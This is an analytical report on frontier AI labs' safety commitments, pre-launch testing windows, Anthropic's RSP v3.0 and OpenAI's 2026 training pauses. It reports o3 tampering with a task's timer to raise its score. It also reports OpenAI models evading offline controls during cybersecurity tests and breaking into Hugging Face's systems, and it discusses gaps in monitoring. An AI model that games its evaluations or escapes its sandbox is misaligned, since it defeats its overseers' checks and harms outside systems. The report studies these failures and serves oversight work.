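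None of these people gave a number of chips, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. If the promise meant 20% of the 2023 fleet every year, the team was far behind. If it meant 5% a year, "nothing close to 20%" could describe a team that was getting its full share, though the refusals make that unlikely. And if most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI could still keep its promise by using the compute elsewhere before July 2027. The sources' account is much stronger evidence that the team lacked the compute for its plans than that OpenAI broke the literal terms of the promise.

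Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources told Kahn that the team's access to compute got worse after this, and that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its allocation. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the team was already short of chips and the shortage got worse without Sutskever to argue for it.

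### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in the middle of May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why on X. Fortune (2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's posts are the most valuable evidence because he signed them and had run the team, but he claimed less about compute than the anonymous sources did. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He didn't mention the 20% in the posts or say who had refused which requests. He also had a broader complaint about OpenAI's priorities that went back years, so more computing power might not have kept him there.

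OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a report by The Verge that TechYes copied. Alignment research at OpenAI therefore continued, but without a dedicated superintelligence team or the two leaders who had made the promise. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. OpenAI later closed other teams that did related work, including the one described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

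Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint reply and set out a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, they wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work about controlling more powerful future models. This testing would also need compute, but it would serve OpenAI's next products more directly than the Superalignment team's research had.

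### A broader version of the promise

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

OpenAI told US lawmakers that it would keep the promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes a reply in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, committed 20% of computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Bloomberg reported no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. In a post on X that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

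The original text partly supports Altman, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But it meant contributions to aligning superintelligence, and it had described its work on the safety of current models as separate. If "safety efforts" includes that work, OpenAI can count compute it would have used anyway, such as the compute for screening ChatGPT traffic for misuse. It could then reach 20% without giving long-term alignment research any extra compute.

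Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, his version covers more kinds of safety work and a larger pool of chips than the 2023 promise did. Outsiders can't check either version without knowing which chips OpenAI counts and which work it counts as safety.

### What came out at the Musk trial

Several people from this period testified in the spring of 2026 at the Oakland trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. None of the reported testimony settles how much compute the Superalignment team received.

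Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote, so he was already considering it when OpenAI announced the team, which he was to lead with one other person. That could explain early refusals only if Altman or the other executives suspected it at the time.

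Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Her testimony agrees with Leike's complaint about priorities, but the account of it in The Mendocino Voice (2026) doesn't mention the Superalignment team's chips. The same report says that Campbell heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but news reports from May 2024 are better evidence for the date.

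In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman rejects the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft tried to "steal a charity" and defends the for-profit structure as the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict does not settle the dispute over its promise of 20% of its computing power.

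### Whether a shortage explains the refusals

OpenAI was clearly rationing compute, since it set quarterly budgets and had a special procedure for requesting extra chips. But nobody has reported how often it refused these flex requests from its capability researchers. If it refused most of theirs too, the Superalignment team was suffering from a general shortage, whereas if it usually granted them, OpenAI's leaders had decided that the other work mattered more.

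The second explanation seems likelier, because OpenAI had publicly promised this team computing power and, according to the sources, gave it far less than promised. The chips probably went to other research rather than to customers. McGrew ran research, which Epoch AI estimates still used more of OpenAI's compute than serving customers did in 2024. A shortage made the promise harder to keep, but OpenAI chose which research would go without.

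The leadership dispute makes it harder to isolate the effect of scarcity. After November 2023, the team's senior leader, who had tried to remove the chief executive, was no longer coming to work. Such a team might lose compute even at a lab with plenty of chips. The change of approach that Altman and Brockman described could also have reduced the team's compute, if it began before they announced it. Only the source who said that the problems began at the outset points to a cause that predates the attempt to remove the chief executive, and that cause could have been either scarcity or a low opinion of the team's research.

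There is also little evidence here that the team's share of computing power fell. Five people said its access got worse over the roughly six months after November 2023, but they gave no figures. Because OpenAI was adding chips quickly, the team's share could have fallen even if it had kept every chip it started with.

Neither Leike nor Kahn's sources linked a refused compute request to a particular launch. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o the same week Leike resigned, but the Superalignment team worked on methods for future models and was not responsible for testing GPT-4o. Refusing the team compute would have delayed those methods but would not have shortened the tests on GPT-4o. A lab could therefore neglect this kind of research for years and still finish every safety test before launch.

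## Shorter testing before launches, 2024 to 2025

Four launches in 2024 and 2025 drew complaints that the lab had put the release ahead of safety work: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who worked on GPT-4o and o3 said testers had too little time. Critics said OpenAI had tested the wrong version of o1 and Google had published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

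### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In July the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team felt pressed to finish a new set of catastrophic-risk tests in one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of them: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson admitted that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

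OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a longer process. More than 100 outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested successive versions of the model between early March and late June. OpenAI also ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities throughout development, with "a final sweep" before launch. Both accounts can be true if the rushed week was that final sweep.

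METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-4o only after OpenAI had launched it to customers. The red-teaming also continued for about six weeks after that, but much of it concerned speech, and the May release produced only text. OpenAI published the system card 87 days after the launch, on August 8.

The late results were reassuring. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in GPT-4o's ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium because GPT-4o's written arguments were slightly too persuasive to count as low risk. The hurry therefore doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model, but the company launched GPT-4o without knowing what METR and Apollo would find.

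In response to the story, a White House spokeswoman cited the companies' voluntary commitments on independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. But outsiders rarely tested models before launch at the time. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. So the May deadline may not be the reason METR tested GPT-4o late.

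### o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. In the system card, o1 often scored below o1-preview, the version it was replacing. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* collects the explanations that followed. In one, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that OpenAI had run its catastrophic-risk tests on an earlier version saved during training, which followed instructions less well than the released model.

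Someone asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Mowshowitz objected that certifying this requires an upper limit on what a model can do, while testing a weaker version gives only a lower limit. OpenAI did not respond substantively to Mowshowitz's questions over the next two days. In May 2025, it told CNBC that it had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too minor to require new tests.

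The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also tested o1, during what they called a limited period of access. They did not say how long it lasted. They shared their first findings with OpenAI before the release. Their report came out on December 18, 13 days after the release, according to UK AISI.

The version the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public model, which matters little when testing what a model can do. Its trouble using software tools and formatting its output was a bigger problem, and the institutes had to adapt their tests to it. On 40 hacking challenges, it solved 45% at least once in ten tries, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of their tests.

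### o3

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. It cited eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

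The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the drop, because it compares the six months of a whole testing campaign with the "just days" that particular people had. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but does not say how long any of them had the model.

At least one outside group, METR, had longer than that to test o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR put it at three weeks. METR tested earlier checkpoints, though OpenAI says it also gave its outside assessors the final candidates. Apollo, the two government institutes and the security company Pattern Labs also tested the model. OpenAI published the card on launch day, with summaries of outside results. Of the four, o3 has the best record on the order of testing, publication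 and release, even though its testers complained loudly about speed.

METR had enough time to find that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. On one task, which was to speed up a program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*).

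ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 model was different from the version it had shown four months earlier, in December 2024. ARC Prize had tested the December version on reasoning puzzles. The gap between the two versions therefore doesn't mean that testers had four months with the public model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety", and that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published system cards with their models. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had run its internal tests before the release and that the documents were coming, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). OpenAI had also recently published the system card for Deep Research,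 its research agent, weeks after the agent's first release.

On April 16, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days after it released the model. In the card, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a full technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

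Whether Google broke a promise depends partly on what counts as a release. Google called the spring version a preview and tied its full report to general availability. Critics argued that Google's 2023 transparency commitments applied because the preview was already in public use. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception", as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports. That reply does not establish whether the outsiders had the model before March 25.

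If Google's account is right, it finished its tests in time and only the publication was late. Late publication leaves customers and outside researchers to take the company's word that a model is safe, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. Google hasn't said how long the tests took, so outsiders can't judge whether they were rushed.

### Why testers need time

A model's first scores are often too low because testers haven't yet learned how to get the best out of it. The US and UK institutes first tested o1 on practice tasks and checked the results for faults. They then changed the prompts and the software around the model and ran the full tests. When they found more faults, they fixed what they could and ran everything again. More chips would have sped up these rounds only a little. The institutes wrote that longer testing would have allowed clearer conclusions, and that users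 would probably discover techniques the testers had missed.

METR had the same difficulty with o1. Even after adapting its software to the model, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because o1 had used a tool wrongly. If a model fails 50 of 100 tasks and 35 of those failures are spurious, it could complete anywhere from 50 to 85 tasks once someone fixed the problems behind them. Users have months to find such fixes after the launch.

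Finding rare behaviour, however, takes many attempts. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of seeing no cheating in n attempts is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 5% for 300. Testers with enough computing power can run all 300 at once, so a shortage of chips could seriously limit this kind of test.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that longer testing windows let outside testers design and debug tests for a particular model. Testers can also rerun a worrying result before reporting it, which reduces false alarms. But the lab has to assign staff to oversee the testers and may have to change its release schedule.

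Starting tests on an unfinished version gives testers more time, but the released version of o1 was more capable than the one used in the main catastrophic-risk tests, so those tests probably understated what customers could do with it. OpenAI was clearer about this the following month, when its *o3-mini System Card* listed the checkpoints that the tests covered. A lab can compromise by running the slow tests early and repeating a short set on the final version, but someone then has to judge whether the model has changed too much for the early results to hold.

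### The case for faster testing

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had helped it shorten its evaluations. This is plausible, because a team that has already written a set of hacking challenges can run it on the next model in much less time than it took to write. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used a text-to-speech system to read written test questions aloud, which let it reuse existing tests on the voice model and run many more tests.

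OpenAI acknowledged that the speech tests also had gaps. Equations and code convert badly into speech, and synthetic voices may not capture the intonation, background noise and interruptions of real conversations. Several of the automated tests existed only because red-teamers had first explored the model by hand and found problems worth measuring. Automation therefore saves much more time in testing for known dangers than in discovering new ones.

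Another defence is that a model much like its predecessor needs less retesting. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that basic outside access may be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in capability calls for deeper access and more information. The defence fits GPT-4o fairly well, since its English text and code were about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's, but it fits o3 poorly, because METR found o3 more capable than any other public model and ahead of its projected trend. Relying on similarity is also somewhat circular, since a lab has to test a model to learn how similar it is. A quick first round of automated tests could show how similar it is, provided the launch date can move if the results are surprising.

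### What caused the short windows

| Launch | Known testing time | What came late | Cause that sources name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | One week for the rushed catastrophic-risk tests | METR and Apollo tests; system card | Fixed launch date |
| o1, December 5, 2024 | Not disclosed | Catastrophic-risk tests on the released version; institutes' report | Pace of releases, according to one employee |
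| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Not disclosed | Model card; technical report | None |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | "Just days" for some testers; 15 days or three weeks for METR | Nothing reported | Competition |

None of the accounts cites a lack of chips. The closest is the Financial Times story about o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the story's sources complained of fewer resources as well as less time. "Resources" could mean computing power, staff or both.

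The sources blamed GPT-4o's shortened testing on a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Nobody has reported that a chip shortage delayed training. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said in the same months that they lacked compute, but the people who described the GPT-4o tests complained about the deadline instead, which suggests that chips were not their main problem.

Roon's explanation for o1 was the number of cards OpenAI had to write, which suggests that staff time was short. It does not explain why the tests used an older checkpoint. Rerunning them would have taken some compute, but the employee gave only "various reasons" for the choice. OpenAI's new image generator took most of the attention the week Gemini 2.5 Pro launched, but that competition is not evidence that Google held back the card to launch sooner. Writing up finished tests takes very little compute, so a compute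 shortage is an especially poor explanation for a late card.

### Testing windows in 2026

Labs rarely say how long their own staff tested a model, so the best comparison over time comes from outside testers. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect the published figures and spot-checked them. The list ends in April 2026 and covers only models with a disclosed testing time.

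| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
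| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, so outside testing windows did not shrink consistently after GPT-4. The two windows from 2026 are short again, but they involve different testers, and SecureBio examined only biological risks, so they can't establish a new decline. The UK institute's testing windows for Anthropic are easier to compare, and they shrank from eight days to three working days between two consecutive Opus models.

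Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a window of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of these windows was longer than that minimum. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received it four weeks before release, which is 20 business days if METR kept its access until the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch.

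The clearest example of a test that the schedule ruled out comes from the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. It declined to give any formal assessment after deciding that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and more chips would not have helped design them.

Outside testers had more time to examine some models in early 2026, though not as part of a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16 and examined the risks from agents the companies were already using internally.

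## Anthropic's change to its promise to pause, February 2026

A safety test protects the public only if a bad result can delay the launch. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing any model that became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world can become less safe if a careful lab stops alone.

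### The original rule

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet a serious risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it began to show that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

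Each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic had to secure the weights against theft before it trained an ASL-3 model any further. Before releasing the model, it also needed protections against misuse that expert red-teamers could not bypass. If its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

To avoid overshooting a level, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. A model just below the trigger at one test would have four times as much effective compute at the next, leaving a 1.5-fold margin before the danger point. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready,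 training would stop until Anthropic finished them or showed that the test had been too cautious.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but not because of ordinary competition. If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

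### How the rule loosened before 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records several changes from October 2024. Anthropic moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also replaced two fixed numbers, the sixfold margin and the use of 1% of compute to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would make. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date. Removing the 1% figure would have made it easier to use less compute for testing, but there is no sign that this was the purpose.

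The exception for rivals also grew. By 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it said it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

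By then, Anthropic had dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause and undertook only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". In May 2025, the month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question. It would still have had to pause the training of comparable or stronger models if its security was inadequate.

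### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations to the industry.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Pause training or withhold release, with an exception for careless rivals | No general promise to pause |
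| ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Required | Kept |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, and doubling the pace of progress | Only the doubling |
| Public reports | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
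| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against labs with weak safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

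In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy updates page that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

On February 10, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. The timing invites suspicion, but crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a pause. The old policy required only ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 anyway.

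Under the old rule, crossing the other research threshold had stricter consequences. If a model doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic had to have security against theft by states, or pause until it did. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This estimate is only loosely comparable, because the policy counts AI progress as a whole and measures it against the years 2018 to 2024. But it suggests that the old promise could have been tested within a year of its removal.

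### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on with weak ones, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace. The lab that stopped loses its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world may then be in more danger than if the lab had kept going. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

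Anthropic had once hoped that governments would act in time, but in its announcement it explained why it no longer counted on this (Anthropic, 2026). One reason was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

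Finally, Anthropic thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that said security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

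*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further problem with the old rule. Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

### When a lone pause would help

The argument can be reduced to a comparison. A lab that pauses alone makes the world safer if

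r > d + l

where r is the risk its own model would have added, d is any extra risk from the way rivals respond, and l is the harm from lost safety research and influence. If rivals slow down too, d is negative.

The size of r depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least protected model that is good enough, so once a rival offers one, a careful lab's pause prevents very little. Accidents are different because each lab's model can go wrong independently. If five labs each run a 2% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one lab stops and the others don't react, the chance falls to 7.8%, so the pause removes almost a fifth of the danger. Anthropic's claim that its own addition to the risk would be small is much more convincing for weapons than for models that escape control. Its two remaining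 promises to delay apply when no rival has a comparable model or when rivals have made theirs safe, and r is likely to be large in both cases.

Rivals are most likely to follow a pause if they already share the worry behind it, or if the evidence is strong enough to persuade them or their government. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results would have been a poor basis for one, since a sceptical competitor could read them as showing nothing. A competitor that wants to overtake would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it can keep training even if a compute shortage prevents it from taking on many new customers.

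The harm to safety research depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. A lab that stops for six weeks to finish a classifier stays close to the frontier, but one that waits years for security against state attackers does not. Withholding a release also harms research less than halting training, since staff can keep studying the finished model. Anthropic held back models later in 2026. Its argument is a good reason to abandon an open-ended promise, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't have promised a delay of up to, say, three months.

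### What the promise was worth

Competition was the most predictable pressure on the promise, and Anthropic's 2023 footnote shows that the company had considered it. A promise that gives way to competition binds a lab only when the lab would lose little by keeping it. Anthropic withdrew the promise before a situation arose that would have tested it, so it is unknown whether the company would have paused.

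People also disagree about how firm the promise was. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old commitments to pause as "implied". That understates the 2023 text, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause", but it is a fairer description of the later versions, which had a broad exception for rivals. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding.

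Still, the old policy did get some safety work done. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop the better misuse classifiers it needed for ASL-3, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is likely to judge its own policy generously, but the claim about classifiers is believable, because when a launch depends on a safeguard, the people building the safeguard can insist on help from busy colleagues.

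Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will apply the same pressure through public goals. By April it had met two of these goals, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These are modest tests, since starting a security project is much easier than achieving the security it aims for.

Williams and Freund first reacted to the revision "rather negative[ly]" but came to see it more favorably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their promises without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. On balance, they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They argue that using the old exception instead would have encouraged Anthropic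 to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

The new policy has not removed that temptation. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway. It must then describe the overall danger openly. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve the report. But the company mostly judges its own progress. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information, although in April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request reviews.

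Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. The 2025 version at least included an estimate that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of employees, but Version 3.0 contains no such figure.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing danger. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning that it creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

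OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably more than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

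OpenAI's clause was stricter than the exception Anthropic had at the time. It applied only after a rival had released a system, while Anthropic could use its exception when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition Anthropic had not set. If every lab followed OpenAI's clause, this condition would prevent them from repeatedly undercutting one another, though one careless lab could still lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's framework is also stricter on paper than Anthropic's 2026 version because it keeps a general rule that development stops at the highest level of danger.

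### Whether a compute shortage played a part

Neither company gave a shortage of compute as a reason. Anthropic named competition, ambiguous tests, politics and requirements that it could not meet alone. OpenAI's clause is only about rivals. OpenAI's reasons for the wider update included more frequent releases, which it attributed to reasoning methods that improve models "without as much training". If anything, that means chips limited new model launches less than before.

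The closest either came to discussing compute scarcity was Anthropic's remark that safety work can be hard to "appropriately prioritize and resource" because it may conflict with competitive and commercial priorities. This remark applies to staff as much as to chips. Anthropic found security against states the hardest requirement, and meeting it mainly takes specialists, slower ways of working and government help.

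A shortage could still have made a pause more expensive, because a lab that has reserved chips years ahead must keep paying for them during a long pause. But a lab that paused training during a shortage could use the freed chips to serve customers it had been turning away, and that revenue would cover part of the cost of the delay.

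## OpenAI's pauses and the GPT-6 Astra launch, August to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still required safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, regardless of release plans. Anthropic had dropped this kind of rule. In August, OpenAI had to consider applying the rule for the first time, to a model called Astra. Over the next two months, OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, and between the two pauses it launched Astra as its new flagship.

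### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In July, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them offline during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

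OpenAI was already monitoring its models, but mainly when staff used them and during frontier training runs. It did not monitor every test in which a model used tools. It also missed an earlier warning. In late May, one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was. OpenAI restarted the tests once it had fixed the July problem. More compute could have allowed wider monitoring, but it would not have got the warning to the right people.

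After the incident, OpenAI immediately halted any run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one. The Associated Press counts this as OpenAI's first halt (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

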